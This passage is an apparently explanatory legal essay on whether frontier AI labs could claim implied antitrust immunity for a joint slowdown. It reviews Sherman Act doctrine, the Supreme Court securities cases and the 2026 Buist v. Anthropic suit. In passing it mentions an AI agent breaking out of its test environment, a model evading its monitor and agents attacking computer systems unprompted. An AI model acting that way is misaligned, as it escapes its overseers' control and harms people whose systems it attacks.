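# Implied Antitrust Immunity and Frontier AI's Lack of a Sector Regulator

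## Why rival AI labs face antitrust risk and what an immunity does

Antitrust immunity exempts certain conduct from United States antitrust law, so a court dismisses a claim over that conduct without weighing the harm to competition. Congress sometimes grants immunity by statute. Where it has not, courts have occasionally inferred immunity from the way a federal agency regulates an industry, which lawyers call implied immunity. The standard example is the securities industry, where the Supreme Court has more than once rejected antitrust suits over joint conduct by brokers and exchanges because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises so much of it.

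Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no sector regulator. They compete hard, but during 2026 the heads of several labs began to argue publicly that they should slow down, preferably together. An understanding among rivals to hold back their products is close to the core of what antitrust law is meant to prevent, and in September 2026 four paying customers sued over one. Whether an immunity could protect such cooperation depends on how much government supervision the law requires and how much AI labs actually have.

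### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement between separate firms. A lab that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate section 1, even if its customers are worse off and its rivals soon do the same. But a jury can infer an agreement from what the firms did and what they told each other, even if they signed nothing.

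Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, would forbid nearly every business contract, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has interpreted it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market. If the plaintiff does, the defendants must offer a procompetitive justification, such as a better product or a lower cost. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The process is slow and expensive, but it favors defendants. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court observed that nearly all rule-of-reason cases of the previous 45 years had failed at the first step.

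Courts hold a few types of agreement among competitors illegal *per se*: price fixing, bid rigging, market division and limits on output. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants lose, whatever their reasons were. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, that these agreements are so likely to harm competition that courts ordinarily condemn them without looking further. Yet the Court declined to apply the per se rule to the output limit in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some things. Antitrust lawyers therefore argue first over whether the per se rule applies, and the answer often decides the case.

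### Who can bring a case

The Justice Department can sue for an order ending an agreement, or it can prosecute. It reserves prosecution for per se offenses, for which a company can face a fine of $100 million and an executive up to ten years in prison.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no criminal powers. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and covers everything that section 1 of the Sherman Act covers, and somewhat more. For example, the FTC has brought cases over invitations to collude that no competitor accepted, where section 1 would not apply because there was no agreement. A chief executive who publicly proposes a joint slowdown could therefore face an FTC case even if no competitor agrees.

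State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents and under their own states' antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs have the strongest financial incentive to sue, because the Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone injured in their "business or property" by an antitrust violation recover three times the damage plus lawyers' fees. A consumer who overpaid for a product qualifies. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole trebled sum and cannot make the others contribute.

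A friendly administration only partly protects the labs. The Justice Department can decline to challenge an agreement it approves of, but that decision doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, considers the problem from the position of a lab's general counsel, who has to weigh years of litigation, treble damages, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general with their own priorities. Felstead argues that this prospect deters cooperation even where the labs might eventually win.

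### A pause agreement and an incident exchange

Rival frontier labs might make a *pause agreement*, in which they agree not to train models beyond a set capability level until a safety test is passed. They might also set up an *incident exchange*, in which they send one another reports of dangerous behavior by their models, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a fairly detailed pause agreement, which Felstead examines. It begins with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops further work on it, and the other developers are notified and stop developing similar models. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for a fix, and work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has similarly said that it expected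 to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The scheme's antitrust risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, under nothing more than public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. A formal pact would commit competitors to supply less than they otherwise would, and Felstead thinks it risks per se condemnation as a naked limit on output. If every lab instead signs a separate contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, Felstead finds the arrangement more defensible but still exposed, since one firm's failed test would suppress another firm's product. Commitment, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists.

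The Justice Department has previously challenged an alleged agreement about the pace of technical progress. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to suppress competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The case ended in a consent decree, so the court did not rule on whether such an agreement is illegal per se.

It is also unsettled whether the per se rule would apply to a pause agreed among AI labs. Courts are supposed to reserve that rule for restraints they have long experience with, and they have no such experience with a ceiling on training that lifts when a model passes a test. Labs under a pause would also keep selling their existing models and competing on price. But frontier labs compete mainly on capability, so a ceiling on it would remove far more rivalry than a common rule about a minor feature.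 A per se claim against a formal pause is therefore serious but not certain to succeed. Whether a safety motive could justify the pause under the rule of reason is a separate dispute.

The incident exchange is much safer because nobody in it agrees to limit output. Courts judge a bare exchange of information under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), and they look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The structure counts against the labs, since there are only a handful of them and each could learn a good deal from a rival's disclosures. But it helps them that a technical account of how a model evaded its monitor tells a competitor little about prices or launch dates. If the reports included training schedules, planned releases or computing budgets, the exchange would start to resemble the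 ones that have got firms into trouble, because such details help competitors coordinate without an explicit agreement.

An exchange can also turn into a pause by small steps. The Alaga and Schuett scheme includes an incident report, which is the notice sent to other developers after a failed test. The duty to stop work on receiving that notice adds the danger. Labs that keep the notice but drop the duty have something close to the incident exchange, and each can respond as it sees fit. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, who is generally less worried about antitrust risk than Felstead, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver implies.

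### Immunity and a defense on the merits

A lab that argues in court that the pause made AI safer, or that competition survived it, is defending itself on the merits, so the court has to hear evidence about markets and effects. A lab that claims immunity argues that antitrust law does not apply to the pause, even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true, including the harm. A judge can often settle that question on a motion to dismiss, before discovery, when the parties must hand over internal documents.

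An immunity matters most in a per se case, where the law does not let defendants justify their agreement. Once a plaintiff has proved the agreement, an immunity may be the defendants' only remaining protection from liability. It matters less under the rule of reason because the labs have a fair chance of winning without it, though it could still spare them most of the expense of litigation. Even that saving is not guaranteed. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals circuit that includes California, a defendant whose claim of state-action immunity is rejected at the start must litigate the rest of the case before appealing.

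Immunity can come from three places. Congress can write an *express exemption* into a statute, as it did for farmers' cooperatives in the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 and, within limits, for insurers in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Courts can infer *implied immunity* from a federal regulatory statute that does not expressly grant it, if they find the regulation clearly incompatible with the antitrust claim. *State-action immunity* protects restraints that a US state adopts as its own policy. It dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited raisin sales. Private firms can share in this immunity if they pass a two-part test from a later case, *Midcal*. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine separately protects lobbying, so labs may jointly ask the government for a slowdown even where antitrust law bars them from agreeing on one themselves.

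Of the three, an express exemption raises the fewest doubts because the court can read it in the statute. When a regulatory statute does not mention antitrust, the Sherman Act remains in force, and a court can find implied immunity only by concluding that the newer statute repealed part of the older one by implication. Courts presume against implied repeal of any federal statute. They must give effect to both laws if they can, and they find an implied repeal only where the two cannot be reconciled or the later law plainly replaces the earlier one.

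Courts presume against implied repeal because creating an exemption is a legislative decision. Congress knows how to write one, as it did for farmers and insurers, and a judge who supplies a missing exemption takes over that decision. The Supreme Court has been especially firm about this in antitrust. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), it ruled against a merger that a federal banking regulator had already approved, and wrote that it strongly disfavors implied repeals of the antitrust laws.

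A statute's silence on antitrust therefore counts against a lab claiming immunity. Government interest in AI safety, or even active encouragement, does not displace the Sherman Act unless the lab can point to a regulatory scheme that antitrust law would disrupt. State-action immunity involves no implied repeal, because it rests on the idea that Congress never meant the Sherman Act to cover the states' own decisions. The Supreme Court has nonetheless said that it disfavors this immunity, much as it disfavors repeals by implication.

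### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit to raise these problems for frontier AI grew out of an essay. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

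Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step carries the antitrust risk, which Amodei recognized when he described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, a report for the Associated Press, quotes the passage that later became important, which says that the government would not have to take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

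This proposal was milder than the pause agreement. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under section 1 the difference is one of degree, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly have still agreed to restrain what they supply. The September essay also recommended coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes antitrust lawyers suspicious, because each lab keeps its position only if the others are not free to overtake it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and a general slowdown tends to benefit the leader.

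Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement on the day the essay appeared. Altman also welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not believe it needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, dates that remark to two days after the essay. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

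On September 18, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in a case called *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. They allege a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to slow the improvement of competing products. They demand treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

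The plaintiffs argue that a subscriber pays each month for a product that competition keeps improving, so the subscription is worth less if the four companies agree to improve it more slowly. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own accountability with collective restraint. They accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself, and they do not allege that the safety fears are fake.

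The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement consists almost entirely of public statements. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and no confidential witnesses, and quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that the essay was the offer and the executives' replies were the acceptance. They trace the coordination back to July 2026, when senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood their actions as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

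Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a commitment, particularly when the essay sets no rate or date and asks for the government's help. The July statement was also largely an appeal to government, since its signers wanted official support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. Lehane's confirmation helps the plaintiffs more because it shows actual dealings between competitors. But those weeks of work could have concerned evaluations or incident reports rather than the speed of development, and his remark, as Stan reports it, does not mention SpaceXAI.

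Damages look even harder to win. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, and to recover money they would have to show how much better their chatbots would have become without the alleged deal. They would have to prove less to get the injunction, because the Clayton Act allows injunctions against threatened harm.

The plaintiffs also tried to rule out an immunity defense in advance. They allege that no waiver of the kind Amodei wanted exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has compelled the conduct. The last point matters because, as Felstead notes, firms that stop work under a binding legal mandate are obeying the law rather than conspiring. The defendants' public remarks before the suit do not contradict the three allegations. Amodei asked for a waiver, which presupposes that he had none, and Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without an exemption.

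None of the four companies had an immediate response when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19, the day after the filing, and they had not yet answered the complaint in court. The plaintiffs say they would not object if the companies asked Congress for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has already told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to give them one.

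## The case that regulation displaces antitrust law

The argument for inferring antitrust immunity from a regulatory statute is that the statute would not otherwise work as Congress intended. Congress puts an expert agency in charge of an industry, and the agency decides that competitors may cooperate in some respect. If a jury can then award treble damages for that cooperation, firms will not dare to do what the agency permits. On this view, a judge who finds implied immunity is giving effect to the statute rather than taking over a decision that belongs to Congress.

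Most of the support for this view comes from four Supreme Court decisions about the securities industry. In its July 2007 report *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity*, the Congressional Research Service found two routes to immunity in the case law. A defendant can show a specific conflict, in which the agency has power over the challenged conduct and an antitrust suit would contradict how it uses that power. Or a defendant can show pervasive regulation, in which the agency supervises the industry so extensively that antitrust suits would disrupt its work, even if no single provision covers the conduct. Judges call the conflict they are looking for "clear repugnancy" or "clear incompatibility", which mean the same thing.

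### Silver v. New York Stock Exchange

Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas. Neither belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, but both relied on private telephone lines to other dealers, including Exchange members, because a dealer who heard prices late could not compete. Members needed the Exchange's approval for such lines. It temporarily approved Silver's in 1958, but in February 1959, without warning him, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. By his account, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank badly.

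In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the disconnection of a nonmember dealer's private phone lines to Exchange members as a group boycott, which would have been illegal per se in an unregulated industry. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members. The Court accepted that this duty included regulating members' dealings with outsiders, since an unreliable outside dealer could harm a member's customers and public confidence in the Exchange. The appeals court had exempted whatever the Exchange did under its general rulemaking power, but the Supreme Court refused to go that far. It held that judges must reconcile the Act with antitrust law, and that they may infer a repeal of antitrust law "only if necessary to make the Securities Exchange Act work", and then only as far as necessary.

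The Exchange lost because the SEC could order it to change its rules but had no jurisdiction to review how it applied a rule in a particular case. No public official could examine whether cutting off Silver protected investors or merely hurt a competitor, so an antitrust court was the only check. The Court still allowed the Exchange a narrower defense if it could show that the particular act served the aims of the 1934 law. But the Court found that those aims could not justify cutting off a firm without telling it why or letting it reply.

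A footnote in the Silver opinion helped later defendants more than the result helped later plaintiffs. The Court wrote that "a different case would arise" if the SEC could review a particular exchange ruling and judges could then review the SEC's decision. It noted that the SEC already had this kind of power over discipline by dealers' associations. Defendants could infer that they needed an agency with authority over the specific act the plaintiff challenged.

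### Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange

Stockbrokers had fixed their commissions since 1792. In the Buttonwood Tree Agreement, which created the New York Stock Exchange, the founding brokers promised one another to charge at least a quarter of one percent. The Exchange suspended or expelled members who undercut the fixed rate. A House committee reported in 1913 that the rule's acknowledged purpose was to prevent competition. In 1971 Richard Gordon sued on behalf of small investors over the fixed commissions on trades under $500,000 and demanded $1.5 billion in treble damages.

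The exchanges had a good argument for immunity. The 1934 act let the SEC order an exchange to change its rules on subjects including "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission." Congress adopted that wording seven years after the Supreme Court held price fixing illegal per se. Congress knew how brokers set their rates and chose to have the SEC supervise the practice instead of banning it.

The SEC had also used the power. The exchanges had submitted their rate changes to it since 1934. Its early review was light, but in 1958 it began to study whether the rates were reasonable, and the Exchange agreed to lower some of them. The SEC published a six-volume study of the securities markets in 1963, and from 1968 it demanded specific changes. In 1971 it introduced competitive rates for the part of an order above $500,000, and a year later it lowered the threshold to $300,000. On May 1, 1975,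 it abolished fixed commissions for public customers. Congress wrote that ban into law in June, but allowed the SEC to bring fixed rates back if it made certain findings.

Later that month, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the exchanges in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1975). The Court reasoned that antitrust law aims only to protect competition, while the SEC must also consider the economic health of investors, the exchanges and the industry. A court and an agency with different aims are likely to set different standards, and an exchange might be unable to satisfy both. The SEC's power to supervise commissions would mean little if an exchange could owe treble damages for following a schedule that the SEC had accepted.

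The SEC had never formally ordered the exchanges to fix their rates, but the Court held that the agency's long scrutiny and approval had the same effect as an order. That helps defendants a good deal, because regulators often supervise an industry through letters, studies and negotiation rather than formal orders.

The Court also found a conflict over future commissions because the SEC kept the power to reintroduce fixed rates. The SEC had just abolished them, and both securities and antitrust law would probably forbid them from then on. The possible future conflict was enough to defeat the request for an injunction, even though the regulator and the antitrust plaintiff wanted the same thing at the time.

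The Justice Department, which had sided with Gordon, wanted a trial on whether the exchanges needed fixed commissions. The Court answered that this question matters only if there is no immunity, and that immunity depends on whether the lawsuit would interfere with a scheme that puts the SEC in charge of commissions. The exchanges could therefore win without a trial, on the record of what Congress and the SEC had done.

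Justice William Douglas, a former SEC chairman, joined the opinion but cautioned that the mere existence of a power of review could not justify immunity. He would displace antitrust law, which protects the public's interest in competition, only where the agency was "actively and aggressively" doing an equivalent job.

### United States v. NASD

On the day it decided Gordon's case, the Court also decided one about mutual funds, which pool investors' money and must buy back an investor's shares on demand. Before 1940, some dealers traded fund shares outside the official sales channels and undercut the official price. The funds called this the bootleg market and, with their distributors, used contracts to suppress it. The Justice Department sued several funds, distributors and brokers, along with the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a private body that made rules for dealers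 who traded outside the exchanges.

In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), the government mainly challenged vertical agreements, which are made between firms at different stages of distribution. The agreements required brokers to charge the public offering price even when they only matched a buyer with a seller, and barred them from trading fund shares with one another. The U.S. Supreme Court found the specific conflict with antitrust law in one section of the Investment Company Act of 1940, which allowed a fund to restrict the transfer of its shares if it disclosed the restriction and complied with any SEC rule on the subject.

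The SEC had not made any such rule in 35 years, and the Justice Department argued that an unused power could not conflict with antitrust law. The Court disagreed. Congress had let the funds adopt restrictions first and given the SEC power to veto them, so the Court treated the SEC's acceptance of the restrictions for more than three decades as an informed judgment that they were appropriate. It concluded that the SEC's power to tolerate these agreements could not be reconciled with a rule that they are always illegal.

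The remaining count was harder for the defendants because no statute required or authorized the conduct it alleged. That conduct was a horizontal conspiracy by NASD and its members to stop a secondary market in fund shares from developing, for example by discouraging people who asked whether such trading was legal. By five votes to four, the Court nevertheless held the conduct immune because the SEC's supervision was pervasive. The SEC decided whether a dealers' association qualified for registration, approved the association's rule changes, and could impose changes it had requested if the association refused to make them. It also said that it weighed competition when it used these powers.

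By then the Justice Department was no longer attacking NASD's rules, only the association's unofficial interpretations of them and its members' conduct. The Court saw no meaningful difference, because the SEC could oversee the interpretations as well as the rules. It said a lawsuit over conduct so close to the agency's responsibilities would expose the defendants to "duplicative and inconsistent standards".

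Pervasive regulation is the broadest ground for immunity in the securities cases, because a defendant who relies on it doesn't need a provision about the particular conduct. But the Court relied on more than the amount of regulation. The alleged conspiracy was meant to encourage the same restrictions that the SEC had accepted for decades, and the Court called that close relationship "fatal" to the government's complaint. That reasoning would not have applied to a conspiracy on a subject in which the SEC had taken no interest.

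### Supervised self-regulation

NASD and the New York Stock Exchange were self-regulatory organizations, which are private industry bodies that make and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's review. These organizations need immunity more than most defendants because their ordinary work looks like an antitrust violation. When brokers adopt a rule about how members of their group may sell shares, they are competitors agreeing on terms of trade, and when they expel a member for breaking it, they are jointly refusing to deal with a competitor.

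Congress required them to do these things. Under the 1934 act, an exchange could not register with the SEC unless its rules provided for disciplining members who violated fair principles of trade. The Maloney Act of 1938 created a similar arrangement for dealers outside the exchanges, and NASD registered under it. While Douglas ran the SEC, he said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. In *Silver*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted him and acknowledged that such self-regulation would involve restraints of trade that might be unreasonable in another setting. If courts applied the usual antitrust rules without allowing for the statute, they would punish the exchanges for carrying out a duty Congress gave them.

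Agency supervision keeps a self-regulatory body from being merely a cartel. A group of brokers has an interest in high commissions and few competitors, and it can describe almost any restraint as protection for investors. An agency that can reject or rewrite a rule, or reverse a decision made under it, can test that description. Where the agency lacks that power, as the SEC did in Silver's case, the antitrust court has to test it instead. A code of conduct that rivals write for themselves, and that no official can change, would give them little help in arguing that regulation displaces antitrust law, even if the code were responsible.

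Congress strengthened the SEC's authority in the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, which became law three weeks before the *Gordon* and *NASD* decisions. One declared purpose was to make the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organizations uniform. The old law listed the subjects on which the SEC could order changes, and the amendments replaced that list with a general system for reviewing the organizations' proposed rules.

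The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, later turned this link between immunity and self-regulation into a limit. In its 2005 decision in the Credit Suisse case, according to the Justice Department's summary, the court recognized two narrow situations in which courts may find implied immunity. It tied the pervasive-regulation ground to suits against the activities of a self-regulatory organization that the SEC extensively regulates. The defendants, who were private investment banks, took the case to the Supreme Court.

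### Credit Suisse v. Billing

A company making an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, usually hires a group of banks called an underwriting syndicate. The banks present the company to investors in a series of meetings called a road show and ask how many shares each investor would want at various prices, a process called book building. They use the answers to estimate demand and recommend a price. They then buy all the new shares at a discount, which is their commission, and resell them to investors at a fixed price. Syndicates thus depend on competing banks agreeing on price and quantity.

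In January 2002, a group of 60 investors sued ten leading investment banks over the IPOs of several hundred technology companies between 1997 and 2000. New shares were in high demand at the time, and the investors alleged that the banks had agreed to make buyers pay extra to get any. They described three practices:

- *Laddering*: the buyer had to promise to purchase more of the same shares after trading began, at rising prices.
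- *Tying*: the buyer had to purchase other, less attractive securities from the bank.
- *Excessive commissions*: the buyer had to pay the bank unusually high commissions on later purchases.

The investors said that the scheme had inflated share prices.

The district court dismissed the case because the SEC either permitted the conduct or had the power to regulate it. The Second Circuit reinstated the case. According to *Supreme Court Finds That Securities Laws Preempt Antitrust Laws in IPO Litigation* (2007), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the Second Circuit found no sign that Congress meant to protect such conduct, and no provision that an antitrust suit would make useless. It also reasoned that the SEC could not compel the practices and had never authorized them, whereas the SEC had authorized the specific conduct in earlier cases that ended in immunity.

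The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), reversed the Second Circuit and threw the suit out. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for six justices. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but would have held that joint underwriting does not violate antitrust law in the first place, while Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the securities statutes expressly preserved antitrust remedies. From the two 1975 decisions, Breyer drew four factors that point toward clear incompatibility:

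1. The regulator has legal authority to supervise the activities in question.
2. It exercises that authority.
3. If both bodies of law apply, there is a risk that they will subject firms to conflicting requirements or standards.
4. The conduct lies squarely within the area of the market that the regulatory statute governs.

The banks easily satisfied three of these. The SEC had legal authority to forbid, permit, encourage or limit virtually everything underwriters do, including what they say to customers during a road show. It had used that authority to write detailed rules for those conversations and to sue banks that broke them. Investors had also won damages under the securities laws for almost identical conduct. The joint marketing of new shares was central to securities regulation, because companies use IPOs to raise capital and the SEC considered cooperation among underwriters essential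 to a successful offering.

Only the risk of conflict was seriously in dispute. The investors pointed out that the SEC had already disapproved of the practices in their complaint and was unlikely to change its position. If antitrust law and securities law both forbid a practice, they argued, a bank can obey both by avoiding it. Breyer accepted, for the sake of argument, that the SEC would go on disapproving, but he still found the two laws clearly incompatible.

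### Why a conflict remained when both laws forbade the conduct

Breyer answered that a court could not punish the forbidden conduct without also deterring conduct that the SEC wanted. Until an underwriter had finished distributing new shares, SEC rules barred it from asking customers what orders they planned to place immediately afterwards, a question that can be part of a laddering scheme. But the SEC encouraged underwriters to ask how many shares a customer wanted to hold in the longer term, such as three to six months ahead, and at what prices the customer might buy more, which helps underwriters find investors who will keep their shares.

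Suppose an underwriting bank and an investor discuss, in a single telephone call, how long the investor will hold the shares and when it might buy more. The plaintiff would offer the call as proof that the bank insisted on laddering, and the bank would offer it as proof that it was looking for long-term holders. Reasonable jurors could believe either. The rules on payment drew equally fine distinctions, since a bank could favor a customer who had bought other services from it, provided the customer had not paid too much for them. A jury with no experience of the business would have to decide how much was too much.

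A court would also have to judge whether an SEC prohibition was likely to last. The Gordon decision protects conduct that the regulator forbids today but might allow later, so a plaintiff can safely challenge only conduct that will stay forbidden. Breyer doubted that anyone except a securities expert could make that prediction.

Mistakes were even more likely because plaintiffs could sue in dozens of federal courts, before different judges and juries with no expertise in underwriting. Because the outcome would depend on ambiguous conversations, similar facts would probably produce different verdicts, and a bank operating nationwide would have no single interpretation to follow.

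Banks would respond by being overcautious. A bank that faces treble damages if a jury misreads a conversation will avoid the conversation, even though the SEC allows it and the offering may depend on it. The SEC asserted its pervasive regulatory authority in *In re Initial Public Offering Antitrust Litigation*, a brief written at the district court's request. Breyer quoted its warning that refusing immunity would have a "chilling effect" on lawful joint activities important to the economy.

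He then concluded that antitrust suits would add very little. The SEC was already enforcing its rules against these practices, and injured investors could recover damages under the securities laws. The SEC also had a statutory duty to consider competition when it made rules, so it was already doing part of an antitrust court's job. Congress had recently made securities suits harder to bring, to weed out weak ones, and investors could avoid those limits if allowed to bring the same complaint as an antitrust claim.

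The decision therefore rests on a comparison of the harms and benefits of antitrust suits. Mistaken verdicts were unusually likely and would discourage cooperation that the capital markets needed, while the suits would add little deterrence.

Parts of this reasoning would apply to almost any regulated business, since regulators often draw fine lines and juries are rarely expert in the industries they judge. Breyer conceded that similar problems exist "to some degree" in other antitrust suits, but he relied on how severe they were in this case and on the value of joint underwriting, which neither the SEC nor the plaintiffs wanted to abolish. Where competitors have no recognized need to act together, a mistaken verdict harms the public much less, and the argument is much weaker.

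As a compromise, the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, had proposed that the trial judge first determine whether the forbidden conduct could be separated from the permitted conduct, and let the suit continue if it could. The government feared that a broader ruling would protect underwriters even if they openly divided the market among themselves. Breyer rejected the proposal because the trial judge would face the same fine distinctions and ambiguous evidence. But he added that market division was much less central to underwriting, and he expressed no view on whether it would be immune.

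### How broad an immunity the cases support

*Credit Suisse* extended protection from antitrust suits to private firms that were not self-regulatory organizations, for conduct that their regulator had neither ordered nor approved. *Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws* (Kling 2011), a *Yale Law Journal* piece defending the decision, draws a general standard from it and argues that antitrust suits should give way whenever the SEC has jurisdiction over an activity and is actively reviewing its merits, whatever the SEC has decided so far.

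Critics of the decision object that the earlier cases protected only conduct the regulator had approved. Kling replies that this misreads those cases. By the time the Court decided Gordon's case, the SEC had abolished fixed commissions. In the mutual fund case, the SEC had asked NASD several months earlier to ban some of the agreements at issue. Kling also cites *Pan American World Airways v. United States* (1963), in which the Court ordered an antitrust suit over divided airline routes dismissed even though the aviation regulator disapproved of the conduct and had asked the Attorney General to sue.

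Kling is right about the SEC's position in 1975, but the SEC had only recently begun to disapprove of the defendants' conduct. It had accepted that conduct for most of the period covered by those two lawsuits, whereas in Credit Suisse, at least by the plaintiffs' account, it had not. The 2007 decision therefore went further than the earlier ones, even if it built on Gordon's reasoning about future conflicts.

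Kling's policy argument is more original. Breyer worried that the threat of mistaken verdicts would change how banks behave, and Kling adds that the SEC would behave differently too. Suppose the SEC wants to allow most of a practice but prohibit an abusive version. If that prohibition exposes the whole practice to antitrust suits, the SEC may protect the useful part by approving everything, including the abuse. With a broad immunity, it can prohibit only the abusive version and enforce that prohibition. Kling concludes that giving antitrust courts less to do could, paradoxically, lead to more action against anticompetitive conduct.

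The argument works only if the regulator cares about competition and acts to protect it. Kling mentions the obvious doubts: the SEC may spend too little effort on competition, it may become too close to the industry it oversees, and it cannot impose treble damages. On the first, Kling points out that Congress has told the SEC not to adopt a rule that burdens competition unless it has a good regulatory reason. An agency without such a duty would be a much weaker substitute for an antitrust court.

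Soon after the Credit Suisse decision, Arnold & Porter told its clients that plaintiffs in such a case must now show that no conflict exists and that the SEC is not actively regulating the conduct. This reading is too generous to defendants. The Court had said in the NASD case that only "a convincing showing" of clear repugnancy can justify implied immunity, and Credit Suisse left the burden of making that showing on the firms seeking immunity.

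In all three cases that the defendants won, the SEC supported at least part of their claim to immunity and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers opposed it. A regulator's statement that a lawsuit would interfere with its work is valuable evidence of a conflict, and frontier labs have no sector regulator to make such a statement.

It is also uncertain how much of this law applies outside the securities industry. Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, wrote in *Phonetele v. AT&T* (1981) that there is no "mechanically universal doctrine" of implied immunity. In the passages Kling quotes, Kennedy attributed the securities industry's broad protection to the financial crises that had led Congress to regulate it and to the rulemaking and enforcement duties Congress had assigned to the industry itself. He warned judges against applying conclusions about one industry to another without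 examining the differences. The federal court hearing the Buist case is in the Ninth Circuit.

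## The case that regulation and antitrust law apply together

Most regulated firms in the United States must also obey antitrust law. The Justice Department can sue a bank or a power company for suppressing competition, even though examiners supervise the bank and a utility commission supervises the power company. Defenders of this arrangement argue that regulation and antitrust law usually serve different purposes. An agency may make sure that a bank can repay its depositors without checking whether borrowers have a choice of lenders. If a court sets antitrust law aside because of that supervision, nobody is left to protect competition. On this view, Congress may choose to accept that result, but it must do so explicitly.

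### Philadelphia National Bank

In 1960, banking was among the most closely supervised industries in the country. Banks needed government approval to open, add branches or merge. Government agencies also limited the interest banks paid on savings and the amount a national bank could lend to one borrower. Examiners could inspect all of a bank's affairs whenever they thought it necessary, and an agency that found unsafe practices could end the bank's deposit insurance. Banks therefore tended to follow the examiners' recommendations without a formal order.

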